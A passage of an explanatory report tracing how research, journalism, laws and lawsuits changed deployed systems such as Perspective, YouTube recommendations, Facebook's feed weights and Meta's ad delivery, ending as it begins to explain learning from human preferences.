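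Jigsaw's researchers explained the cause in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017). They studied a model trained on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. People had labelled each comment as toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, because people often used it as an insult. The model had too few harmless uses to learn from, so it treated the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

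About 9.6% of the comments in a test sample from the same source were toxic. A rough calculation from that rate suggests that nearly 60% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with about 11% of those containing "black". The imbalance therefore explains the high scores for "gay" much better than those for "black".

Dixon and colleagues addressed the problem by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were not toxic. They chose the passages so that, for each badly affected word, about the same share of examples was toxic as in the whole dataset. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, since toxic comments tend to be short. In a check of 1,000 passages, 99.5% were not toxic. The additions increased the size of the dataset by less than 4%.

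To measure the bias, they wrote templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___", and filled them with identity terms from a list of 51. This produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. A false positive is a harmless sentence that the model marks as toxic. For each term $t$, they compared its false positive rate with the rate for the whole test, and added up the gaps:

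$$\text{false positive equality difference} = \sum_{t} \left| FPR - FPR_t \right|$$

Suppose the overall rate is 10%, and the rates for three terms are 40%, 10% and 5%. The gaps from the overall rate are 0.30, 0 and 0.05, which add up to a score of 0.35. A model whose rate for each term equaled the overall rate would score zero.

The table compares the original model with the repaired one and with a control, which received the same amount of randomly chosen Wikipedia text. The last two rows give the probability that the model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one.

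| Measure | Original | Control | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in false positive rates | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Gaps in false negative rates | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| Correct ordering, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| Correct ordering, test sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |

The repair cut the gaps in false positives by 29% and barely reduced general accuracy. The control did not improve, so the choice of text mattered, not just the quantity. But most of the gap remained, and the method could only help with words someone had thought to list.

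Jigsaw said it had also used this technique to train a model available through Perspective, the public service. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) tested that model and another available through Perspective. It also replaced some of the earlier measures with more informative ones. One measures how often a harmless comment that mentions a group scores below a toxic comment that does not, which shows whether the model is likely to silence people for mentioning that group. For this work, the researchers released nearly two million real comments with human labels, 450,000 of which were also labeled for the identities they mentioned.

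### Who prompted the repair

Google's teaching material *Pinpointing the Bias* credits people outside the company with finding false positives in Perspective. It explains that Perspective had done well on its original tests and that Jigsaw had also audited the human labels. After users found the false positives, a second audit traced them to the training data. This is a clearer record than most companies leave, and the repair closely matches the complaint.

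It is less certain that the criticism came before Jigsaw began working on the problem. When Roberts wrote about the criticism on 7 September 2017, an unnamed person familiar with Jigsaw said the company was already adding context to its training data, so its researchers may have known of the problem before the newspapers did. The press could still have made the repair more urgent, and Google was still asking for help with it in July 2018. In *Fairness matters*, Hutchinson (2018) acknowledged that Perspective might mistake positive uses of words like "lesbian" for abuse, and introduced Project Respect in response.

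West's and Engadget's tests were much less rigorous than Gender Shades, but they also showed engineers specific failures that anyone could reproduce.

### Dialect, and the end of the service

Racial bias arose from dialect as well as identity terms. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective disproportionately flags African-American English, and cite 2019 work by Sap and colleagues that found the same pattern in academic classifiers. Jigsaw's repair was poorly suited to this problem. A dialect differs in grammar and spelling as well as vocabulary, so there is no short list of words to balance, and Wikipedia articles contain little African-American English. Adding more labelled comments could even make the model worse if the people labelling them misread the dialect as rude.

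When Fortune (2019) asked about racial bias, Jigsaw said it was paying attention to context when structuring its data, and pointed to its earlier work on identity terms. That work had not fully solved the problem. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* describes a later test in which "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32%, while the same sentence with "French man" scored 3%. These scores are much lower than those of 2017, but the test sentences are different, so we can't tell from the scores how much the model improved.

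Outsiders had trouble tracking improvements because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a version history. Hartmann and colleagues describe one check in which researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labeled toxic fell by 49%. Nobody outside Jigsaw can tell which criticism, if any, led to this large change in a deployed system.

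By then, Perspective was used well beyond comment sections. Developers of language models used its scores to remove toxic text from training data, and then to grade the finished models' output. If Perspective wrongly flagged text in a dialect as toxic, the models were trained on less of that dialect, and a test based on the same scores would not reveal the loss.

Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Perspective API* attributes the shutdown to falling demand for a separate tool of this kind as AI has become more capable. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so researchers can keep studying it. They have also asked Jigsaw to release the old models and the instructions it gave its labellers, because nobody can establish why the dialect bias arose without them.

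### YouTube recommends fewer borderline videos

Critics of YouTube objected to what the site promoted. Reporters at BuzzFeed News and *The Atlantic* started with harmless news or entertainment clips and followed the recommendations to fringe and conspiracy videos, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Tries To Reduce Spread of 'Borderline Content,' Misinformation* (2019).

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake miracle cures or claiming that the earth is flat. The videos could stay on the site. Human evaluators, including outside experts such as doctors, judged a sample of videos, and YouTube used machine learning to extend their judgments to the rest. Tubefilter's *YouTube Says Watch-Time On ‘Borderline’ Content By Non-Subscribers Has Dropped 70%* reports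 that YouTube began in the United States and later expanded the system to eight other countries, including Britain, Brazil and Germany.

This was an engineering change to a deployed system, and it was close to what the critics wanted. The main evidence that they caused it is that it came after their criticism. In its announcement, YouTube also cited a milder complaint, that people who watched one cookie recipe kept seeing cookie videos afterward, and mentioned hundreds of other changes to recommendations in the previous year. The company was clearly adjusting the system anyway, but the kind of content it chose to target fits the press coverage much better than it fits the complaint about cookies.

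YouTube's first figure, in June 2019, was a fall of more than 50% in the United States, but YouTube was inconsistent about what had fallen. In the copy of *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) on Google's Indian blog, YouTube wrote that the number of views from recommendations had fallen by half, while on its main blog it wrote that watch time had. The two measures can differ a good deal, since a person who opens a video and leaves after ten seconds adds a view but hardly any watch time.

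By December, after more than 30 separate changes, YouTube reported a 70% drop in watch time for borderline videos. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019) compares average watch time over four weeks in September and October with the level in January. It covers only American viewing that came from recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to, so it leaves out viewing by subscribers and viewing that came from searches. YouTube also decided which videos were borderline, and said in June that its systems were getting better at identifying them. If the category changed during the year, the two periods are not directly comparable. Borderline videos made up less than 1% of American watch time by the company's count, but that is still a great deal of viewing on a site of YouTube's size.

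Outsiders cannot see watch time, but they can record what YouTube recommends. For a study published in 2020, Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot and Hany Farid used software to identify conspiracy videos among the recommendations that followed clips from many popular channels. They also found that YouTube recommended such videos less often after the announcement, although the decline later partly reversed. Their method imitated a viewer with no history on the site, so it could have missed what YouTube showed to people who already watched conspiracy videos. The study supports the company's claim that recommendations changed, but not the figure of 70%.

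### How Facebook weighed a reaction

The record for Facebook is much richer because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave Congress a large collection of internal documents, which journalists then obtained. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin list dozens of them in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, including memos on experiments and launches. Engineers and researchers wrote these for each other rather than for the public.

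Facebook's News Feed gives each post a score for each user and shows the highest-scoring posts first. The score depends partly on how likely people are to respond to the post and how many points each kind of response is worth. In late 2017, people were commenting, liking and sharing less, and Facebook quickly drew up a new points system, according to Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. The company called its goal "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a share without text five, and a substantial comment or a share with text 30, according to Hagey and Horwitz (2021) in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Facebook then multiplied the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

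An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Of the people who see a photo of a friend's dog, 20% will like it, 1% will react with "love" and 0.5% will comment. Of those who see an insulting political post, 5% will like it, 6% will react with "angry" and 1% will comment.

| Post | Points with every reaction at 5 | Points with "angry" at 0 and "love" at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.40 | 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.37 |
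| Insult | 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.65 | 0.05 + 0 + 0.30 = 0.35 |

The insult ranks first under the old weights and second under the new ones, although the responses to both posts are unchanged. The real system used thousands of other signals.

### Three years of cuts

Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, trace the weights year by year. The changes to the reactions were:

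| Date | "Angry" | "Love" and "sad" | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 | Presumably still 1.5 |

Facebook initially weighted emoji reactions above likes because choosing an emoji takes slightly more effort than clicking "like" and so suggests a stronger response. It also tended to set high weights on new features to get people to use them. In public it said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes". Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticizes the newspaper's headline for singling out anger when Facebook had treated all five new reactions alike. The criticism is fair, but the equal treatment was also the engineering problem, because the system gave a post the same credit for upsetting people as for delighting them.

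An employee had warned early on that the weights could favour controversial posts and let in more spam and abuse. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic political posts and poor-quality news. That April Facebook introduced a way to demote posts that drew unusually many angry reactions, though it is unclear from the documents how widely the company used it.

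Employees then proposed cutting the weight of "angry", "wow" and "haha" to that of a like, or to zero. Managers stopped the plan shortly before it was due to take effect worldwide. The idea came up again later in 2019 during a debate about protecting democratic norms, when another employee suggested removing the "angry" button altogether. Managers again did not change the weights.

The only explanation that Merrill and Oremus quote for why these proposals lost is caution, rather than the business value of anger. A staff member wrote that "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". Facebook's leaders were apparently uncomfortable ranking one emotion above another, and some employees thought anger had legitimate uses, such as in protests against corrupt governments.

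Further research finally persuaded Facebook by showing that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions to their posts, whether from friends or strangers. In 2020 Facebook first cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 and then, in September, set the weight of "angry" to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and used Facebook as much as before. Running that test in 2019 might have settled the argument a year earlier.

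### The proposal that lost to engagement

A different part of the formula shows the conflict with business goals more clearly. Facebook gave a post extra points if it predicted that people further down a chain of shares would comment on or share it. Employees called this "downstream MSI". In tests, reducing it for political and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made this change in the spring of 2020.

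Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then asked Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to extend the change to other subjects. By her account, he was willing to test it but not to launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI was the measure that had produced the problem). In August 2021, more than a year after Stepanov's briefing, the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

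By then, outsiders had warned Facebook, some of them privately. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to the company that its new formula rewarded divisive posts. He had a commercial interest, but Facebook's data scientists cited his complaint in a memo. Company researchers also heard from a Polish political party whose staff estimated that the change had raised the share of their posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Such reports helped employees who wanted to alter the formula, but did not give them the authority to do it.

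Facebook's attempts to limit harm could also fail for purely technical reasons. Most posts scored a few hundred points, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that some scored as much as a billion. When the system classified a post as harmful, it could halve its score, but a post with a billion points would still have half a billion and stay at the top of the feed. Live video could count for up to 600 likes, and Facebook reduced this to 60 only after the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

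Nearly all of these changes came before the articles of 2021, so the articles cannot have caused them. The changes came mainly through internal research. Earlier public debate also played a part, though perhaps an unhelpful one. Zuckerberg presented the 2018 formula as a response to research suggesting that passive viewing was bad for people. He also presented it as a sacrifice, because he expected people to spend less time on the site. They did, but Facebook's tests found that the decline in comments slowed too, and the memos show that reversing this decline had been a reason for the change from the start. Concern about well-being helped justify a formula that Facebook's researchers later blamed for making content on the site angrier.

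### The Santa Clara Principles

Platforms also had a principles document of their own. A group of campaigners and academics met in Santa Clara, California, in February 2018 and published its proposals that May, according to the Santa Clara Principles coalition (2018). They asked for three things, which Benton Institute's *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation* summarises:

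- Numbers: publish how many posts the platform removes and how many accounts it suspends.
- Notice: explain the rules to everyone, and tell each affected user the reason for a removal or suspension.
- Appeal: give users a way to challenge the decision.

These are far more specific than most of the principles Jobin and colleagues counted. Anyone can check whether a company has published a number or provides an appeal button.

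Twelve platforms endorsed the Santa Clara Principles: Apple, Facebook, GitHub, Google, Instagram, LinkedIn, Medium, Reddit, Snap, Tumblr, Twitter and YouTube. Several have the same owner, so fewer than twelve companies made the commitment. *The Santa Clara Principles*, published by the coalition of the same name, credits some platforms with notable progress but judges that "very few companies have fully met the demands". New America's *The Santa Clara Principles 2.0* is slightly more positive, noting that more companies now offer transparency and safeguards to users. Neither scores individual companies, and some of the progress may be due to laws that require similar reports.

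Even full compliance would have done little about the problems at YouTube and Facebook, because the principles' three demands of 2018 concern removed posts and suspended accounts. YouTube could stop recommending a video without removing it, and Facebook's weights determined what billions of people saw without deleting anything. The principles addressed concerns that platforms were taking down too much, while the employees trying to change Facebook's formula were worried about what it promoted.

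### Meta's changes of 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced changes to fact-checking and to its rules on hate speech. Its automated systems would focus on illegal content and the most serious violations, and it would rely more on user reports for lesser ones. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, such as bullying and hate speech.

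Meta presented the first results as a success, reporting in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that mistaken enforcement in the United States had fallen by about half and that the amount of violating content was largely unchanged in most areas. But Facebook acted on only 3.4 million pieces of hateful content that quarter, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that mistakes fell partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations.

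The arithmetic supports SMEX's point. Suppose a filter removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. After the company raises the threshold, the filter removes 400 posts, 20 of them wrongly. Wrongful removals have fallen by 80%, but 520 more posts that break the rules stay up. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the harm from those posts compares with the harm of wrongly removing 80 others. Critics of Perspective in 2017 had also asked for fewer false positives, so Meta's aim was not unreasonable in itself.

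Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) acknowledges that violent and graphic content became more common on Facebook because of the changes, and that the company had taken further steps to limit it. The public knows this because Meta kept publishing figures, which is the first recommendation in the Santa Clara Principles. Meta also added new data to the reports on the accuracy of its enforcement worldwide. It planned to publish the reports twice a year instead of quarterly from 2026, a change that Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes to the reporting requirements of European law.

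Ranking is harder to follow because Facebook does not publish its weights and can change them at any time. It confirmed in October 2021 that an angry reaction still had a weight of zero, but it has certainly kept changing the feed. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) looks for the effects in how often users reacted to news, and notes that earlier research had not settled whether such changes affected all news or mainly the untrustworthy publishers they were first aimed at. Without another leak, outsiders have to infer the weights from what users do.

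## Laws and lawsuits against online platforms

Outsiders who sue a platform can demand its internal documents, and a court can order the company to change its software. For most of the internet's history, American law gave plaintiffs little chance of obtaining either.

The obstacle to suing platforms is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of something another person posted. If a user libels somebody on a forum, the victim can sue the user but usually not the forum. A New York court had ruled in 1995 that a service could be liable as a publisher because it moderated its message boards, so Section 230 also protects services that remove material in good faith. The immunity doesn't cover federal crimes or intellectual property. Platforms were immune from almost all other claims over harmful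 posts, so they had little legal reason to change the software that spread those posts.

### FOSTA and the closing of services

Congress removed part of the immunity in 2018 with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA). The Act made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. It also let states prosecute platforms over sex trafficking and let victims sue them for it.

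Platforms reacted before the law took effect. The Senate passed the bill on 21 March 2018, and within two days Craigslist had closed its personal advertisements in the United States, saying it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Reddit banned several forums about escorts the same week. President Trump signed the bill on 11 April. These were crude product decisions. A trafficker's advertisement can look the same as one placed by a willing adult or by someone who only wants a date, and a company that can't tell them apart can avoid the risk most easily by closing the whole section.

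The new law did not cause the best-known closure, that of Backpage, the largest site for sex advertisements. The FBI seized the site on 6 April, five days before the signing, and prosecutors relied on older laws.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on the Act in June 2021. Prosecutors had used the new offence only once by March 2021, partly because they could already succeed with charges such as racketeering and money laundering. No victim had won damages under the Act. The office also found that the online market for commercial sex had split across more sites and that many sites had moved abroad, which made it harder for investigators to gather evidence. Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed 98 sex workers online for the group Hacking//Hustling. About 72% said their finances had become less stable, and about a third reported more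 violence from clients. The respondents were volunteers. FOSTA and the Backpage seizure also came so close together that neither the survey nor the official report can fully separate their effects.

FOSTA led platforms to change very quickly, almost entirely because they feared cases that nobody brought. Evidence that it helped trafficking victims is much harder to find.

### Germany's deadlines

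From January 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) applied in full to social networks with more than two million users in the country. After a complaint, a network had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours and other unlawful posts generally within seven days. Networks faced fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures rather than single mistakes. Those that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish reports on the complaints.

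Critics predicted that networks would delete anything doubtful, since the original Act punished them for leaving up illegal posts but not for removing legal ones. The first reports did not clearly support this prediction. In the first half of 2018, YouTube received complaints about roughly 215,000 items and removed 27% of them. Twitter removed 11% of about 265,000. Facebook received complaints about only some 1,700 items, because it had put the complaint form where few people found it, and removed 21% of them. In 2019 the German authorities fined Facebook €2 million for underreporting complaints.

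Networks rejected most complaints, but we can't tell from these percentages whether the posts they removed were illegal. Networks also checked posts against their own rules first, and deletions under those rules did not count as legal removals. A 2024 study by The Future of Free Speech, a research centre, examined comments that had disappeared from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels. Lawyers judged nearly all of the German comments to have been legal, but the share was also above 85% in France and Sweden, which had no law as strict as Germany's. A comment can also disappear because its writer or the page's owner deleted it. Platforms and page owners therefore remove a lot of lawful speech, but the comparison gives little reason to attribute most of those removals to NetzDG.

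NetzDG's clearest effects on software were complaint forms, review queues and counts of decisions. A 2021 amendment required networks to let users contest removals, as the Santa Clara Principles had recommended in 2018. European Union law replaced most of the Act in 2024.

### From choosing an audience to delivering an advertisement

FOSTA and NetzDG both concerned what users posted. A case about what Facebook's own software did with advertisements led to a better-documented engineering change than either law did.

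In October 2016, reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, bought an advertisement on Facebook for a housing event. They excluded users whom Facebook had classified as having an African American, Asian American or Hispanic "ethnic affinity", and Facebook approved the advertisement within minutes. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids housing advertisements that discriminate by race. Facebook promised to block such exclusions, but it approved the advertisements again when ProPublica repeated the test a year later.

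Fair housing groups sued Facebook in 2018. In a settlement in March 2019, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers for housing, jobs and credit from targeting people by age, gender or postal code. It also had a tool that found users resembling an advertiser's existing customers, which it replaced with Special Ad Audience, a version that was supposed to ignore protected traits.

Advertisers choose who may see an advertisement, but Facebook then decides which of those people actually see it, partly by predicting who will click. A few weeks after the settlement, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues published a study in which they ran different advertisements with identical targeting. Advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while those for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts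 in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sapiezynski and others later found that Special Ad Audience was still biased.

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, formerly Facebook, and settled with it at the same time. The complaint covered the exclusion options, which NAR Focus' *Meta Implements New Housing Ads Platform After DOJ Fair Housing Settlement* (2023) describes, as well as the look-alike tool and ad delivery itself. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether skewed delivery breaks the law. Meta paid a civil penalty of about $115,000, the legal maximum but a trivial sum for the company. It also promised to change how it delivered housing advertisements, which was more expensive.

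### How the Variance Reduction System works

Meta launched the new system in January 2023. Imana and colleagues explain how it works:

1. The system identifies the eligible audience: everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. It calculates each group's share of the advertisements these people saw.
2. Once the housing advertisement is running, the system measures each group's share of its impressions. An impression is one showing to one user. Users state their own sex, and Meta estimates race from surnames and postal codes.
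3. It calculates the gap between the two sets of shares, which the settlement calls the variance.
4. It raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to shrink the gap, and then measures again.

If $E_g$ is a group's share among eligible users and $D_g$ is its share of the advertisement's impressions, then:

$$\text{variance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|E_g - D_g\right|$$

Variance here means roughly the fraction of impressions that would have to move between groups for the shares to match, not the variance of ordinary statistics. Suppose the eligible shares are 15% Black, 20% Hispanic, 55% white and 10% other, and the advertisement's shares are 25%, 20%, 46% and 9%. The differences are 0.10, 0, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.20. The variance is half of that, or 10%.

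The bids matter because Meta auctions every opportunity to show an advertisement. It ranks the competing advertisements by total value, which is the bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a quality score. In a hypothetical example, a landlord bids $1 to advertise a flat, and the advertisement has a quality score of 0.005. Meta expects 3% of women and 2% of men to click, so the total value is 0.035 for a woman and 0.025 for a man. If the rival advertisement has a total value of 0.030 for both, only women see the advertisement for the flat.

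The system could correct this in two ways. Raising the bid for men by half lifts their value to 0.035, and men start to see the flat. Cutting the bid for women by a fifth lowers their value to 0.029, and women stop seeing it. Either change makes the audience more balanced, but only the first, which costs more, shows the flat to anybody new.

The module that adjusts the bids receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance, but not the user's sex or race. A model trained on past data predicts which adjustment will help. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system succeeds, the effect is the same as if it had used those traits directly.

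### The targets and the verified results

The settlement set targets for how many housing advertisements had to stay within a given variance. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* says the targets rose in stages until the end of 2023. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked the results. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the department approved it. For advertisements with at least 300 impressions, the table compares the targets with the first results, which come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023).

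| Variance | First target | Result, January to April 2023 | Final target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% |

Meta met all of the first targets. A later Guidehouse report found that Meta also passed the final targets for race, with 81.3% and 58.8%. The thin margins suggest that the targets were demanding or that Meta did little more than it had to.

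Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse had recalculated them from totals that Meta supplied, so the match doesn't show that those totals were right. Guidehouse also tested Meta's method on artificial data. Meta adds random noise to its estimates of race to protect privacy, and for one artificial advertisement the measured variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3% over 30 runs in which only the noise changed. On average the noise made Meta's results look worse, so it gave the company no obvious advantage, but it makes the figure for a single advertisement unreliable.

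Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements and switched the system on for one of each pair by labelling it as housing. They chose products such as golf and hair care because they expected the delivery to be skewed. In all 18 tests of race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of the 18 tests of gender, the variance was already within 5% without the system. The researchers had to estimate the eligible shares by averaging the results of the advertisements that used the system, which would tend to make those advertisements look closer to the target, but the audiences for the hair product still changed considerably.

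Meta was legally required to use the system for housing advertisements but had voluntarily extended it to job and credit advertisements, so the two uses can be compared. When the hair advertisement had no label, and the system therefore did not apply, 60–65% of the people who saw it were Black. The figure was 43–44% with a housing label and 55–60% with a job or credit label, which was much closer to the result without the system. The test covered only one advertisement, repeated three times, but what Meta described as the same system worked far better where a court could enforce a numerical target.

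### What the targets left out

In the same experiments, the system improved balance but reduced the number of different people an advertisement reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair product, fewer people in both of the groups compared saw the advertisement. For a flat or a job, this would mean correcting an inequality partly by telling fewer people about the opportunity. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an advertiser's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost. The reduced reach and higher cost therefore came from Meta's design and were not necessary for fairness.

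The settlement permitted that design because its targets measure impressions, not reach or cost. An advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as balanced. The targets also count every advertisement equally, however many people see it. Among advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, up to 19% may miss the 10% target for race. In a sample of political advertisements on Meta's platforms, the largest 19% accounted for about 79% of all impressions. Meta could therefore have met its target while leaving most impressions uncorrected. There is no evidence that it did, but Guidehouse's checks were not designed to detect it.

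More than six years passed between ProPublica's first test and the launch of the system. Journalists found the original fault, academics showed that fixing it was not enough, and federal lawyers made Meta change the delivery software. Each step depended on the one before. Publicity had led Meta to make a promise that it failed to keep, and research alone could not force the company to act. Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, after which the settlement would no longer oblige Meta to meet the targets.

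### The trials over addictive design

Housing law gave plaintiffs one way around Section 230, and plaintiffs in thousands of lawsuits over young people's mental health have tried another. They claim that features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications cause compulsive use regardless of what the posts contain. They argue that immunity for other people's posts doesn't cover these features because the companies designed them. Digiday's *The long road to accountability for social media platforms* describes the first verdict as a victory for this argument.

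That verdict came in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026, a day after a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a case the state brought (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and had failed to warn users of the risks (Scientific American, 2026). It awarded a young woman $6 million. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July.

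Six million dollars is a small amount for either company, but if 3,000 similar plaintiffs each won as much, the total would be $18 billion. Investors seem to have made a similar calculation, because Meta's shares fell by about 8% after the verdict.

Most cases since then have ended without a jury verdict. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district settled with every company. Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial began on 28 October. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both plaintiffs, and Meta did so by 30 October, leaving Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant. That month a New Mexico judge also ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users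 about privacy and hate speech. Meta said it would appeal. The penalty is for what Meta told people, so it doesn't directly require the company to change any feature.

### What Meta agreed to change

The changes to software came from the settlement of a case that state attorneys general brought against Meta in 2023. A trial for four of the states opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, before a verdict, Meta settled with nearly every state for up to about $18 billion, while denying wrongdoing. Florida and New Mexico did not join the settlement. Florida's attorney general thought the terms were too weak, according to MTSU.

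The table separates the new requirements from what Meta was already doing. It draws on Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

| Feature for under-18s | Term of the settlement | New? |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram unless a parent agrees to more | Yes |
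| Night | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent allows it | Yes |
| School hours | Most notifications muted | Yes |
| Pauses | Prompts after 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes a day | Yes |
| Likes | Counts hidden | Yes |
| Feed and autoplay | Teenagers can choose a feed without personal recommendations and turn autoplay off | Yes |
| Image filters | No cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup filters | Only the makeup ban |
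| Reports of harmful content | Response to 90% within six hours | New deadline |
| Privacy and content | Private accounts and age-based content limits | No |

Some of the existing protections come from Teen Accounts, which Meta introduced in 2024, after the states had sued but before any verdict. The lawsuit may have encouraged Meta to act, though the company presents the protections as its own initiative.

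The new terms have a much clearer cause, because Meta accepted them to end a lawsuit that sought such changes. Why it settled when it did is less certain. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes James Steyer of the campaign group Common Sense Media, who credits the evidence emerging at the trial and a bill pending in California. The March verdicts presumably mattered too. EPIC notes that the states relied heavily on Meta's own research, obtained through the lawsuit. Employees' warnings thus had more influence in court than they often had inside the company.

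The terms only partly match the March verdict. Autoplay stays on unless a teenager or parent turns it off, and neither list of terms removes infinite scroll. Meta has six months from the judge's approval on 26 August to make the changes (Rijo, 2026, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*), so the deadline is in February 2027.

Some of the terms may have drawbacks. To apply limits to teenagers, Meta must estimate its users' ages, and it will sometimes restrict adults by mistake. Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, reports a concern that several terms would have been unconstitutional if a legislature or court had imposed them. A company can agree to restrictions on speech that the government could not order, and its users take no part in the negotiation. Meta argues that teenagers will move to other apps. It has an interest in seeing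 its rivals restricted, but the states took the argument seriously enough to make about 30% of the money depend on whether TikTok and YouTube adopt similar limits and make matching payments. If these rivals join, the daily limit falls to one hour.

An independent auditor will be able to check hours, notifications and response times. Changes in teenagers' health will be harder to assess, and the published terms set no target for them. Scientific American mentions evidence that young people who use social media moderately report higher well-being than those who don't use it at all. A two-hour limit might therefore help the heaviest users and do little for anyone else. Finding out would require comparing teenagers' health before and after the change, ideally against that of teenagers in Florida and New Mexico, where the settlement doesn't apply.

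## How alignment research has reached deployed AI models

State governments had to sue Meta before it accepted new limits on how it serves teenagers. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, can often change deployed systems more easily because many of them work for the companies that train the models. Their most widely used method spread because it made the companies' products better.

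### Learning from human preferences

Engineers can rarely write a formula for good behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and three colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind used human judgement instead:

1. A program attempts a task. A person watches two short clips of its attempts and picks the better one.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score.
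3. The first program practises to earn higher scores, while the person goes on comparing new clips.

If clips A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

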